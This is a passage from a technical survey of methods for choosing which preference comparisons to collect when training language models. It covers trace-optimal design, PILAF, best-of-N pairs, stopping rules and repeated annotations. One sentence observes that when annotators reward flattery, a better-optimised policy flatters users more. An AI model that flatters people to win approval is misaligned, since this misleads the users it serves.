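In simulations that matched the theory's assumptions, the plug-in design did almost as well as a design that used the true best policy, and both beat choosing pairs at random. A rule that favoured the starting policy's likely responses did badly. The simulated starting policy put most of its probability on a few responses, so this rule mostly compared those few and provided little information about the rest.

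Han and colleagues also simulated 200 prompts with 16 responses each and 12 features per response, and compared their design with two published methods, Dope and ActiveDPO. Dope uses optimal design to learn how people rank items. ActiveDPO chooses pairs using the rewards that the current policy implies.

| Rival method | How much smaller the shortfall was with the trace design |
|---|---|
| Dope | 4–44% |
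| ActiveDPO, in one batch | 58–61% |

The comparison with Dope is more informative because both methods plan their questions in advance. ActiveDPO normally learns from earlier answers, and running it in one batch removes that advantage. The improvement over Dope was also small at the low end of the range.

The first language test used GPT-2-large, which the researchers had fine-tuned to write film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so a good policy wrote positive reviews without drifting far from the starting model. The researchers tested two decisions separately, each with a budget of 175 labels:

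- To choose prompts, they generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and selected 175 of the resulting pairs.
- To choose responses, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and selected one pair per prompt.

The trace design gave a better trade-off between reward and drift than the baselines, both for choosing prompts and for choosing responses. The baseline for prompts took the first 175 pairs, and the baseline for responses took the first two responses to each prompt. The experiments repeated the data generation and policy training 30 times for prompts and 80 times for responses, so the result doesn't depend on a single run.

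A larger test used Pythia-2.8B and 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The trace design selected 50% or 60% of the comparisons for training, while the baseline used the first 50% or 60%. GPT-4.1 judged each trained policy's responses to 500 prompts against the responses that annotators had preferred in the dataset. Policies trained on the trace design's selections had higher win rates than the baseline at both training-set sizes and at all three levels of randomness in the policy's writing.

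This test covers only part of the pipeline. Each prompt already had two responses and a label, so the test involved selecting among existing pairs, not searching a larger pool of responses. Neither language test included D-optimal selection, uncertainty sampling or Dope. The tests therefore show that the trace design beats an arbitrary selection, but not whether choosing comparisons to improve the policy works better than choosing them to make the reward model accurate.

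The models were also small, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Their theory assumes a softmax policy, which turns a score for each response into a probability. It also assumes realizability, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces the best policy exactly. Realizability can fail if the features miss something people care about. In the Pythia test, the researchers compressed each response's features to 128 numbers to keep the calculation manageable, and a distinction lost in that compression can't affect which pairs the design selects.

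In this work, "best policy" means best according to the true reward, which is whatever explains annotators' choices under the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators reward flattery, as ChatGPT users did in OpenAI's 2025 tests, a policy with a smaller shortfall flatters people more effectively.

### Changing how the policy writes the responses

Han and colleagues choose pairs from a pool that the starting policy has already generated. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the policy generates the pairs. The method is for later rounds of training, when the developer has a partly trained policy and wants more answers to improve it.

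They start from a mismatch between DPO's corrections, which depend on the difference between predicted and actual choice probabilities, and the developer's objective for the policy, which depends on differences in reward. Suppose the current policy implies that a response is one point worse than its rival when it is really one point better. The predicted chance of people choosing it is 27% and the true chance is 73%, so their answers lead to a large correction. If the policy instead implies a lead of three points when the true lead is five, the error is again two points, but the probabilities are 95% and 99%, so the answers lead to very little correction. The objective gives the two errors the same weight if the policy writes both pairs equally often.

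PILAF compensates by making lopsided pairs more common. Half the time, the current policy generates both responses as usual. The rest of the time, each response comes from a different altered version of the policy. One exaggerates the changes that training has made since the starting policy, and the other partly reverses them. β sets the size of both alterations. With β = 0.1, the scores that determine each next word move 10% further from the starting policy's scores in one version and 10% back towards them in the other.

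The exact version of the method makes pairs with an implied gap of three points about 5.5 times as common relative to ties, which offsets the 5.5 times lower Fisher information in their answers. Feng and colleagues prove that, apart from a small error, each DPO update then moves the policy in the direction that improves its true objective fastest. The practical version only approximates this because it alters the policy one word at a time and fixes the mixture at half and half.

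The PILAF experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, with a reward model in place of annotators. The results below are from the second round of training. The cost column gives the number of passes through a model per pair, which is 2 for ordinary sampling. Every method used the same number of labels per pair. The objective is the reward minus 0.1 times the drift, so higher is better.

| How the pair is generated | Generation cost | Reward | Drift (KL) | Objective |
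|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | 2 | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of eight, by the policy's own implied reward | 8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| One from the current policy, one from the starting policy | 2 | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | 3 | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through the round, with around 40% less training time and roughly 40% fewer labels. It also had the best objective value when the researchers collected new answers at every training step, at −6.42 versus −7.11 for ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling reached nearly the same reward, but only by drifting much further. When the researchers started from a policy that had overfitted an old dataset, PILAF again ended with a higher reward and less drift.

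The simulated annotator gave PILAF one advantage by choosing between responses exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The correction for lopsided pairs relies on that model, so careless mistakes by real annotators could distort the correction, as they can with BALD. The same reward model provided the labels and scored the final policies, so the test can't show whether people would prefer the results.

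In the first round, the current policy is the starting policy, so PILAF has no changes to exaggerate or reverse and is the same as ordinary sampling. The trace design is meant for this round, so a developer could use it for the first batch of labels and PILAF for later ones.

PILAF and the trace criterion also spread precision differently. Feng and colleagues show that PILAF measures each direction in proportion to its importance. In the example with detail and warmth, that means a 9-to-1 split, which gives a trace of 20, the same as an equal split. PILAF's guarantee therefore depends on the number of directions, however unequal their importances are. Using the trace criterion to choose among PILAF's pairs might save more labels, but the trace doesn't measure PILAF's other benefit, that each update points in a better direction.

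### Pairing the best of several responses

A simpler way to construct pairs is to generate *N* responses, have an annotator pick the best, and pair it with a rejected response, either the worst of the group or a random one of the others. With *N* = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a larger *N* has a drawback, although developers often assume that it gives better data because the chosen response is better.

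The benefit of a large *N* is that it widens the gaps in the scores that the reward model learns. Consider an idealised version in which the annotator makes no mistakes and the rejected response is a fresh random draw. If there are many possible responses, and two of them rank above shares *F*<sub>A</sub> and *F*<sub>B</sub> of all the responses, the learned gap is about

$$(N-1)\,\log\frac{F_A}{F_B}$$

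For responses at the 90th and 60th percentiles, the gap is 0.41 with *N* = 2 and 2.84 with *N* = 8. An estimation error of one point could reverse the ranking with *N* = 2 but not with *N* = 8, so the reward model needs fewer answers to rank the pair correctly with *N* = 8.

However, a large *N* narrows the range of comparisons. The chosen response is nearly always one of the very best, so the data contain few comparisons between middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues call this a loss of connectivity. If the rejected response is always the worst of the group, the data eventually consist of little more than comparisons between the best and worst responses.

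They therefore recommend a large *N* when labels are scarce, because wide gaps protect the rankings from large estimation errors. When labels are plentiful, the errors are small, so they recommend a small *N*, which lets the developer generate less or collect a wider range of pairs.

Their simulations followed this pattern. With few labelled pairs, a larger *N* gave more accurate reward models, but from 8,192 pairs onwards *N* = 2 did at least as well. At 131,072 pairs, *N* = 2 beat *N* = 8 by up to 10%. On real prompts, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writing the responses and an existing reward model judging them, a large *N* again helped when labels were scarce. A small *N* caught up as labels accumulated but didn't do better. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the test pairs in this experiment depended less on comparisons between middling responses.

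The advice for scarce labels depends on how much work each label takes. In the test on real prompts, 2,048 labelled pairs with *N* = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with *N* = 2, but each of the 2,048 required somebody to find the best of 16 responses. A knockout tournament does this in 15 comparisons over four rounds. Pukdee and colleagues say it takes log₂ *N* comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. If annotators compare two responses at a time, the 2,048 pairs therefore require 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary pairs. A large *N* saves human effort only if people can pick the best of a group at a glance, as they might with images, or if a model does most of the sorting.

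The developer can also change which responses go into the groups. The formula for the gap shows that two responses are easier to tell apart when many others rank between them. A developer who mainly needs to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones should therefore include many mediocre responses, which fall in between. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with *N* = 4 by making responses in certain score ranges more or less common. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses improved the reward model's accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. On school mathematics problems, adding high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy, but including fewer mid-scoring responses improved it. The model already solved most of these problems well, so its mid-scoring responses were better than the plausible mistakes that the reward model had to detect. To apply the rule,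 a developer has to know whether the model's usual responses fall between the ones the reward model needs to tell apart.

All of these tests measured the reward model's accuracy, and Pukdee and colleagues leave the effect on the trained policy for future work. Wider gaps could affect the policy in a way that can't be seen from accuracy. In the idealised version, raising *N* from 2 to 8 multiplies every learned gap by seven without changing anyone's preferences. A policy trained on those scores with the same β would drift as far as if β were seven times smaller, so the developer would need to raise β to compensate.

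In Feng and colleagues' experiment, policies trained on the best and worst of eight responses did slightly better than those trained on ordinary pairs, but this required generating four times as many responses. The experiment used the policy's own implied reward to pick the two responses, so the simulated annotator made only one comparison per pair. However, the policy's mistakes about which responses were best also affected which pairs the annotator saw.

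## Asking one question at a time and knowing when to stop

Unlike Han and colleagues' trace design, a method that asks one question at a time can use each answer to choose the next question. It can also stop as soon as more answers are no longer worth collecting.

A sequential method built around a decision repeats five steps:

1. Update the beliefs about people's preferences with the latest answer.
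2. Find the action that is now best.
3. Find the rivals that could still overtake it, given the answers that the remaining budget can buy.
4. Find the question that best separates the leading action from those rivals.
5. Ask the question if it is worth more than it costs. If no affordable question is, stop and take the leading action.

Suppose the company choosing between models X and Y also has a model Z, which rates 4 for accuracy and 5 for warmth. Y rates 5 and 8, so it is better than Z whatever weight *w* users put on accuracy, and the company never needs to ask about Z. X is better than Y only if *w* is above 0.6. Once the answers have made that very unlikely, the company can stop asking questions and release Y, even if *w* could still be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

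### Stopping by value or by accuracy

Many methods stop at a fixed accuracy instead, such as 95% confidence. Suppose the team choosing between concise and detailed responses believes that 70% of users prefer one of the two styles, but starts with no idea which. Each answer costs one unit. The team's confidence depends only on the lead, which is the number of answers for the more popular style so far minus the number for the other. Leads of one, two, three and four give 70%, 84%, 93% and 97% confidence.

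A 95% rule therefore always stops at a lead of four, which takes 9.3 answers on average to reach. The best lead depends on the size of the loss from a wrong choice. In the table, the total cost is the price of the answers plus the expected loss from a wrong choice.

| Loss from a wrong choice | Best lead to stop at | Average number of answers | Total cost | Total cost with the 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
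| 10 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 4 | 9.3 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 17.4 | 20.1 | 42.0 |

In the first row, the 95% rule is worse than tossing a coin without asking anybody, which has an expected loss of 5. In the last row, the rule stops too soon. The best leads come from considering whole sequences of answers, because looking only one answer ahead can wrongly suggest that asking has zero value.

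The loss threshold in Chajewska and colleagues' program for prenatal testing falls between the two approaches because it accounts for the stakes of the decision but not for the burden of answering a question.

### Looking for disagreement that changes the decision

Finding the rivals exactly can be slow, because the program has to work out the best action under every plausible set of beliefs. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shortcut for decisions that minimise a total cost. One of its examples is assigning writing tasks to several language models when the strongest can take only one task. A prediction model estimates the cost of giving each task to each language model, with better results counting as lower costs, and an optimiser picks the assignment with the lowest total.

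Doubling every predicted cost would leave the best assignment unchanged. Wan and colleagues therefore treat each list of predicted costs as an arrow, scale every arrow to length one so that only its direction matters, and measure the distance between the tips. Suppose two prediction models, P and Q, are still plausible, and each predicts the costs of two options in three situations.

| Situation | P's predictions | Q's predictions | Ordinary distance | Directional distance | Do P and Q pick different options? |
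|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 6 and 8 | 5.00 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 1.41 | 0.28 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 3 and 4 | 2.00 | 0.40 | No |

An ordinary measure of uncertainty would rank an experiment in situation 1 highly, even though the disagreement there can't affect the decision. The directional measure gives that experiment no value, but it is only a proxy, and it wrongly ranks situation 3 above situation 2. Comparing the decisions themselves would avoid this mistake but would require solving the optimisation problem for every prediction.

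The method starts with a list of prediction models and experiments more often where the remaining models' predictions differ in direction. After each result, it discards models whose decisions would have led to much greater losses than those of the best model so far. It stops when the remaining models' predictions no longer differ in direction anywhere.

Wan and colleagues prove that this method can stop earlier than a "decision-blind" one, which uses ordinary distances and keeps the models with the smallest prediction errors. Their theorem assumes that

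- the decision is a linear optimisation problem, in which costs add up and the limits on the choices are linear;
- the list of prediction models is finite;
- every prediction is at least some minimum angle away from a tie between two decisions;
- every model that isn't among the best leads to decisions that are worse on average by at least a fixed gap.

Under these assumptions, their method very probably discards all the inferior models after a finite number of experiments. They also construct a case in which the decision-blind method may never discard an inferior model, however many experiments it runs. In that case, two models have equal prediction errors in opposite directions, but only one leads to the right decision. The theorem therefore shows that ignoring the decision can fail badly, but not that it is slower in every problem.

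The assumption about a gap is the hardest to accept for preference data, where two policies are often almost equally good. In Wan and colleagues' bound, the number of experiments grows roughly with the inverse square of the loss the decision-maker will tolerate. Their rule also doesn't account for the effort each question takes, so it could use a huge number of answers to separate two almost equally good policies.

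Wan and colleagues tested the method on more than 60,000 patient records, where the decision was whether to treat someone as having heart disease. Judging prediction models by the losses their decisions caused reduced those losses substantially, and choosing experiments by direction added a moderate improvement. In the test on assigning tasks, which used only 50 short texts, people rated the work of four language models on a scale from 1 to 5. Methods that ignored the decision predicted these ratings well but didn't settle on the best assignment, while Wan and colleagues' method did better than the alternatives.

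### When many questions are almost equally good

In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) choose an experiment by the expected cost of the decision that follows it, much as in EVSI. The decision must also satisfy safety limits despite the remaining uncertainty, for example with 90% probability.

Go and colleagues' program trains a neural network in advance to turn any experiment's result into an approximate posterior. An optimiser then finds the cheapest decision that satisfies the limits. The program calculates how a small change to the experiment would alter that cost and adjusts the experiment accordingly. Go and colleagues prove that uncertainty with no bearing on the limits doesn't influence these adjustments. The proof assumes that the limits depend on the unknowns only through certain linear combinations,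 and that the decision problem is convex, so any solution that is best among its neighbours is also best overall.

In one test, a health authority could measure infections on a single day before setting quarantine rates. In another, a clinic could take one blood sample before choosing a drug dose.

| Decision | Time with the most information gain | Times with nearly the lowest decision cost |
|---|---|---|
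| Quarantine rates | Day 5 | Days 7–11 |
| Drug dose | Hour 17 | Hours 15–23 |

The epidemic example supports choosing measurements by the decision they inform, because the most informative day falls outside the range of days that are good for the decision. The drug example supports this less, because hour 17 was already a reasonable choice. Still, sampling at hour 22 or 23 generally led to a lower dose. In a third test, the program had to place a sensor to find the vertical position of a hidden source. Information gain peaked sharply at the centre of the area, but positions across a broad horizontal band were about equally good for the decision.

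If preference queries behave the same way, a developer can choose among the good ones for convenience, for example by picking the comparison annotators find easiest. However, some of the flatness may be artificial. When a simulated case had no acceptable decision, Go and colleagues filled in the average cost of the other cases, which could hide the harm done by a badly timed measurement.

The method also chooses only one experiment, so it doesn't test when to stop. Scoring a single day in the epidemic example took about 390 seconds, which is too slow for choosing questions while an annotator waits.

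### Forty comparisons about heart transplants

Earlier studies of organ allocation often asked people which of two patients should come first. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) instead asked what the whole system should achieve, and used an optimiser to find a policy that would achieve it. Each option in a comparison described six outcomes of an allocation policy. In their example, one option led to 0.7 more years of life per donor heart than the other and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 95 fewer transplants.

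The researchers assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the six outcomes. Their program first asks up to 30 questions to narrow the region of possible weights, as polyhedral methods do. If the weights are still too uncertain, the program has the person rank small groups of hypothetical outcomes and uses these rankings to rule out others without asking about them. It stops when its estimate is guaranteed to be within a distance of 0.05 of the true weights, assuming the answers contain no errors. In simulations with noisy answers, its estimates had 30% less error than those of a rival method that needed about as many questions.

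The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, answered an average of 39.8 comparisons (range 17 to 74). Others gave up after an average of 8.3, and the researchers excluded them. On average, participants gave the most weight to years of life gained (0.37) and survival on the waiting list (0.28).

Zilberstein and colleagues trained a policy to maximise the average utility function on US records from January to March 2019. They then simulated it on records from the rest of that year. The last column compares each policy's utility with the best achievable with perfect foresight.

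| Policy | Years of life gained per donor | One-year survival on waiting list | Transplant rate in disadvantaged communities | Share of best possible utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US policy | 4.53 | 87.3% | 58.8% | 66% |
| Always choose the most years of life gained | 10.21 | 87.4% | 60.8% | 92% |
| Trained on participants' preferences | 10.10 | 87.4% | 66.2% | 95% |
| Perfect foresight | 10.06 | 87.6% | 67.3% | 100% |

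The simple rule in the second row uses none of the estimated weights, yet it achieves over nine-tenths of the trained policy's improvement over the current policy. The weights mainly add a better balance between years of life and access for disadvantaged patients. Participants cared a lot about survival on the waiting list, but the rate was 87.4% under both policies, so no answer about its importance could have helped choose between them.

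A program that decided when to stop based on the value of another question might therefore have asked fewer questions, and perhaps lost fewer participants. Zilberstein and colleagues aim for a fixed accuracy because they want a utility function they can reuse when the patients, donors or possible policies change. The 95% figure measures how well the policy serves the average of 26 academics' estimated preferences, and patients might weigh the outcomes differently.

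### Choosing the best few

A developer may have to pick several options at once, such as five of 50 candidate models for further testing. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines ratings and comparisons for this purpose. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating gives a rough idea of one item's quality, but rarely shows which of two good items is better. A comparison can show this, but comparing items at random wastes many early questions on items that nobody would select. Ratings should therefore help most at the start, and comparisons later, when the serious contenders are known.

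In each round, the program sets a cutoff so that the expected number of items above it equals the number to select. For each item in the current selection, it calculates how far below the cutoff the item falls on average, given the uncertainty about that item, counting zero when the item is above. For each item outside the selection, it calculates the average distance above the cutoff in the same way. These amounts add up to the expected mismatch loss, and the program asks the question that should reduce this loss most per unit of cost.

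Suppose the typical error in an item's estimated quality is one point. An item estimated to be exactly at the cutoff contributes 0.40 to the loss. An item one point away from the cutoff contributes 0.083, and an item two points away contributes 0.008. Most questions will therefore be about items near the cutoff or items whose quality is very uncertain.

The first version of Goldberger and Rudi's program unduly favoured ratings over comparisons. It gave credit for learning how good the items are on average, which ratings show and comparisons don't, even though this can't affect which items are best. They fixed the flaw by letting the cutoff move with the items' quality. If every item turns out to be a point better than expected, the cutoff rises by a point too.

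The loss from selecting the wrong items provably approaches zero as the budget grows, and in simulations the method clearly beat the few existing ones. Near the end of the budget, the program switches to judging each question by its immediate effect on the selection, because there is little time left for an answer to guide later questions.

The program spends a fixed budget, but it could instead use its calculations to decide when to stop. The expected loss from selecting now is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), and Goldberger and Rudi prove that the mismatch loss is at least as large. So if the mismatch loss is below the price of the cheapest question, in the same units, no further question is worth asking.

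### Labelling records to evaluate a policy

Sometimes a developer has plenty of records and needs to know how well a different policy would have done. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from cheap AI labels on every record and human labels on some of them. Where a record has both, the difference between the two labels corrects the estimate. If the record had a one-in-ten chance of going to a person, its correction counts ten times, to stand in for similar records without human labels. These corrections remove the bias that the AI labels would otherwise introduce into the estimate.

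The bias can be large. One of their datasets consists of notes by outreach workers who help homeless people find housing. Experts estimated that 4.6% of the notes recorded a milestone, while the language model Gemma 3 12B, before any training on expert labels, found milestones in only about 1%.

The estimate is most precise when the chance of sending a record to a person is proportional to how uncertain its human label is. Records of situations that the new policy would reach more often also get a higher chance. Suppose two kinds of record are equally common, the AI labels have typical errors of 0.4 on the first and 0.1 on the second, and people can label a quarter of the records. Labelling 40% of the first kind and 10% of the second reduces the variance due to missing labels by about 35% compared with labelling 25% of each. Since nobody knows these errors in advance, Chae and colleagues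 first have people label a random batch, then use it to choose the second batch.

One test of this method used votes from LMArena, a website where people compare responses from different language models, to evaluate a policy that gave the models equal exposure. At budgets of 30% to 50% of full annotation, the method needed 37–48% fewer human labels than random selection for a confidence interval of the same width. On the outreach notes, it needed 25–31% fewer at broadly similar budgets.

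Collecting labels until the confidence interval is narrow may give more accuracy than the decision needs. With all the available labels, Chae and colleagues estimated that more frequent outreach would raise the share of clients whose housing improved from 22.5% to 27.9% (95% confidence interval 23.0% to 32.8%). A charity that would expand outreach for any improvement already has good grounds to do so. If expansion is worthwhile only when the share exceeds 27.5%, more data could easily change the decision.

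### Early confidence in a fragile decision

All of these methods rely on a model of the answers, and the model may be wrong. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer concise responses but most users prefer detailed ones. The team that stops at a lead of four will probably stop after about nine answers, 97% confident in the wrong default. More answers from the same annotators would only increase its confidence. Methods that focus on a decision are especially vulnerable because they skip questions that look irrelevant but might have exposed the error.

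In *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) study one form of this problem, in which the outcome depends on something that may vary unexpectedly. For example, a doctor might be choosing between two treatments for a patient whose cholesterol reading may be slightly off.

| Treatment | Outcome if the reading is right | Worst outcome if the reading is slightly off |
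|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 6 |

A standard decision-focused method chooses the question that would best reveal which treatment has the better outcome at the recorded reading. It can quickly reach high confidence in A without testing how badly A does at nearby readings. Harikumar and colleagues' robust criterion scores each treatment by its worst outcome within a chosen distance ε of the reading, and by this measure B is better. Their method then picks the question that should most reduce uncertainty about which treatment scores best. When ε is zero, it is the same as the standard method.

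In a simulation with three possible decisions, the standard method's results got much worse when the researchers perturbed the uncertain variable. The robust method did best on average, in the worst case and in the worst tenth of cases. The standard method also changed its recommended decision more often from one question to the next. A team could watch for these changes before it stops asking questions.

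The robust criterion has several drawbacks. In the simulation without perturbations, the standard method chose the right decision more often. The robust criterion also took longer to choose each question, at 271 seconds compared with 163 for the standard one. With 20 variables, it took 585 seconds compared with 247. Someone must also specify which variables might change and choose ε. In a test on data from patients with knee osteoarthritis, where the decision was when to schedule a follow-up, the robust method did well with ε = 0.7. With ε = 20, it guarded against such extreme changes that several simpler methods did better.

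Harikumar and colleagues perturbed the same variables that their criterion guards against, so their results don't show how well it handles errors nobody anticipated. The criterion would help the team with unrepresentative annotators only if somebody had already thought of the difference between annotators and users. An easier check is to set aside a few random questions and see how well the model predicts the answers. Zilberstein and colleagues ended each interview with ten random comparisons, and the estimated weights predicted 75.8% of the answers. The team choosing a default would need to ask users its random questions, because new answers from the same annotators would agree with the mistaken model.

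## When to ask the same comparison again

Repeating a comparison can be useful even when the developer already has an answer, because people disagree about many comparisons and the same person may answer differently a week later. A repeat costs as much as an answer to a new comparison. Whether it is worth buying depends on why the answers differ and on what the developer has to decide.

### Three sources of disagreement

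Suppose a team shows 1,000 users a concise and a detailed explanation of inflation, and 600 of them choose the concise one. At least three situations could produce this split:

- Users are inconsistent. Each one is close to indifferent and picks the concise response 60% of the time, at random.
- Users differ from one another. Six in ten always prefer the concise response, and the rest always prefer the detailed one.
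- The question is ambiguous. It doesn't mention who the explanation is for. Six in ten users imagine a busy adult and choose the concise response, while the rest imagine a student and choose the detailed one.

One answer per user can't distinguish these situations, because two randomly chosen users agree 52% of the time in all of them. The team can identify inconsistent users by asking the same people again a week later. If they are inconsistent, only 52% will repeat their own answer, but in the other two situations everybody will. To separate differences in taste from an ambiguous question, the team has to change the question. If it tells users that the reader is a student and nearly all of them then choose the detailed response, the ambiguity caused their earlier disagreement.

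| Source | Repeat that measures it | Decisions that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Same person, same comparison, after a delay | What to choose for one person; how much to trust a single answer |
| Differences between people | Different people, same comparison, set against each person's own consistency | Whether to personalise or offer a setting |
| Ambiguous question | Same responses, with clearer wording or context | Whether to rewrite the instructions or discard the data |

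Real answers usually mix all three. For example, the researchers in Stiennon et al. agreed with one another on 73% of summaries, and the other 27% included their own mistakes as well as real differences of opinion.

A team that wants a single default for everybody can often ignore whether answers vary because users are inconsistent or because their tastes differ. Users choose the concise response 60% of the time in either case, and the team can measure that rate by asking many different users. Ambiguity is a bigger problem because the 60% then depends on how many users happened to imagine each kind of reader, and extra answers only measure that chance mix more precisely.

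### How often people change their own answers

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured inconsistency by asking people, in ten sessions over two weeks, which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats less noticeable. In the larger of the two studies, the researchers analysed responses from 52 people and showed each repeated pair twice per session. They defined stability as the share of presentations on which a person made their more common choice.

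Stability was at least 99% for the three pairs on which nearly everybody agreed, and 86% to 88% for three controversial pairs. This measure can't fall below 50%, and someone who chose by coin toss on all 20 presentations would score about 59% on average. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

For the most evenly split pair, people chose one patient 53% of the time overall, but the average person made their usual choice 86% of the times they saw the pair. By a rough calculation from these figures, differences between people account for about 60% of the variance in the answers, and inconsistency within each person accounts for the rest. Asking each person only once would have revealed the near-even split but not what caused it.

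People's answers were least stable when their own estimated weights gave the two patients similar priority, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because people took longer over their unusual answers (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one pair). Complexity doesn't seem to explain them either, because one of the pairs with 99% stability differed in all five features, as the controversial pairs did.

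If inconsistency is mostly a sign of near-ties, repeating a comparison seems least useful where people waver most, because someone choosing for themselves loses little by picking the slightly worse option. Boerstler and colleagues object that the choice matters to the patients even though an annotator may be indifferent between them. They recommend repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high, and asking once when preferences are likely to be clear or when 80–90% stability is good enough. Their participants had no personal stake in the choices, so answers from doctors or kidney patients might be either more stable or less stable.

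A smaller test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used AI responses. People compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Preferred the same response again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
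| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Suppose each person has a usual preference and reports it with the same probability on both occasions. Agreement of 73.9% then implies that a single answer matches the usual preference about 85% of the time, and agreement of 58.6% implies about 71%. A slight preference is therefore about as reliable as the 70%-accurate annotator in the A-or-B example. But the test is too small to establish the gap between strong and slight preferences. Even if the 29 slight preferences were independent, the margin of error on their agreement rate would be about 18 percentage points either way.

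The researchers responded by keeping only strong preferences for their reward model, 291 of the 821 usable judgments. This cost less than buying repeat judgments, but it left the model untested on close comparisons. Letting raters answer "no preference" can identify some near-ties the first time a comparison is asked.

### What repeats add to the choice between A and B

In the A-or-B example, the developer starts 70% sure of A, a wrong choice loses 100 units, and one answer from a 70%-accurate annotator is worth nothing. Now suppose several annotators answer, their mistakes are independent, and each answer costs 2 units.

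| Answers | Information gain (bits) | EVSI | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 2 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 8.4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 8.4 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 13.7 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 13.7 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 17.4 | 12 | 5.4 |

The second answer is valuable because the first may have produced a tie. If the first annotator says "B", which happens 42% of the time, the developer is at exactly 50%. The second answer then cuts the expected loss from 50 units to 30, so it is worth 20. If the first annotator says "A", one more answer can't change the choice. The second answer is therefore worth 42% of 20, or 8.4 units, on average.

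A third answer adds nothing on its own, because it never gives the developer a reason to switch options. After two answers, the probability that A is better is 93%, 70% or 30%, and one more answer can move it to 50% but not past it. The third answer leads to that tie 26% of the time, and a fourth answer then breaks it, which adds another 5.3 units.

The best fixed number of answers is four, which gives a net gain of 5.7 units. A rule that looks only one answer ahead requests none, because a single answer has a value of zero and 2 units are deducted for each answer. Boutilier's example with seven outcomes showed the same failure for a series of different questions, but here it occurs with a single repeated question.

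If the developer can stop at any point, the best plan is to keep asking until A leads by two answers or B leads by four. B needs the bigger lead because the developer started out favouring A. Either lead leaves the developer 93% sure. This plan takes 5.4 answers on average and raises the net gain to 11.9 units, about twice the gain from buying four answers in advance.

All of these figures assume independent mistakes, so they depend on the source of disagreement. Suppose annotators are 70% accurate because 70% of them always answer correctly and the rest always answer incorrectly. Six answers from six annotators are still worth 17.4 units, but six answers from one annotator are worth no more than one answer, which is zero. If instead every annotator holds the right view but slips 30% of the time, six answers from one annotator are worth as much as six from different people, provided that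 the annotator doesn't remember the earlier answers and copy them. If there is a 30% chance that the wording misleads everybody in the same way, no number of repeats has any value.

### Why the first answers can be worth nothing

Economists call the value of information concave when each extra piece of information adds less value than the one before. In the table, the information gain follows this pattern, but the EVSI doesn't. In Radner and Stiglitz's (1984) model, which is apparently general, the first tiny amount of information adds essentially no value. Chade and Schlee (2000) explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that free information never hurts, so unless it is useless, its value must rise at an increasing rate somewhere.

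Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, illustrates the result with a choice among finitely many actions. Each action is best over some range of beliefs. Someone who starts well inside a range will still be in it after a slightly informative answer, so the answer can't change what they do. This is why a single answer about A and B had no value unless the annotator was more than 70% accurate.

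The pattern doesn't always hold. If the developer starts at exactly 50%, the first answer is worth 20 units and the next two together add only 8.4. Radner and Stiglitz gave a few examples of diminishing returns, and *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 2013) identifies a class of decisions where returns diminish, including ones with a squared-error penalty. The shape also depends on how information is measured. Whitmeyer finds that one natural measure of the amount of information makes its value concave everywhere, while another almost never does. A developer who pays per answer has to measure information by the number of answers, and can't assume that its value will be concave.

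Expecting more information later can also make an early answer worth buying. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) points out that the promise of free information can lead people to acquire small amounts they should otherwise never acquire. If the developer choosing between A and B knows that one free answer will arrive next week, buying another today is worth 8.4 units instead of zero.

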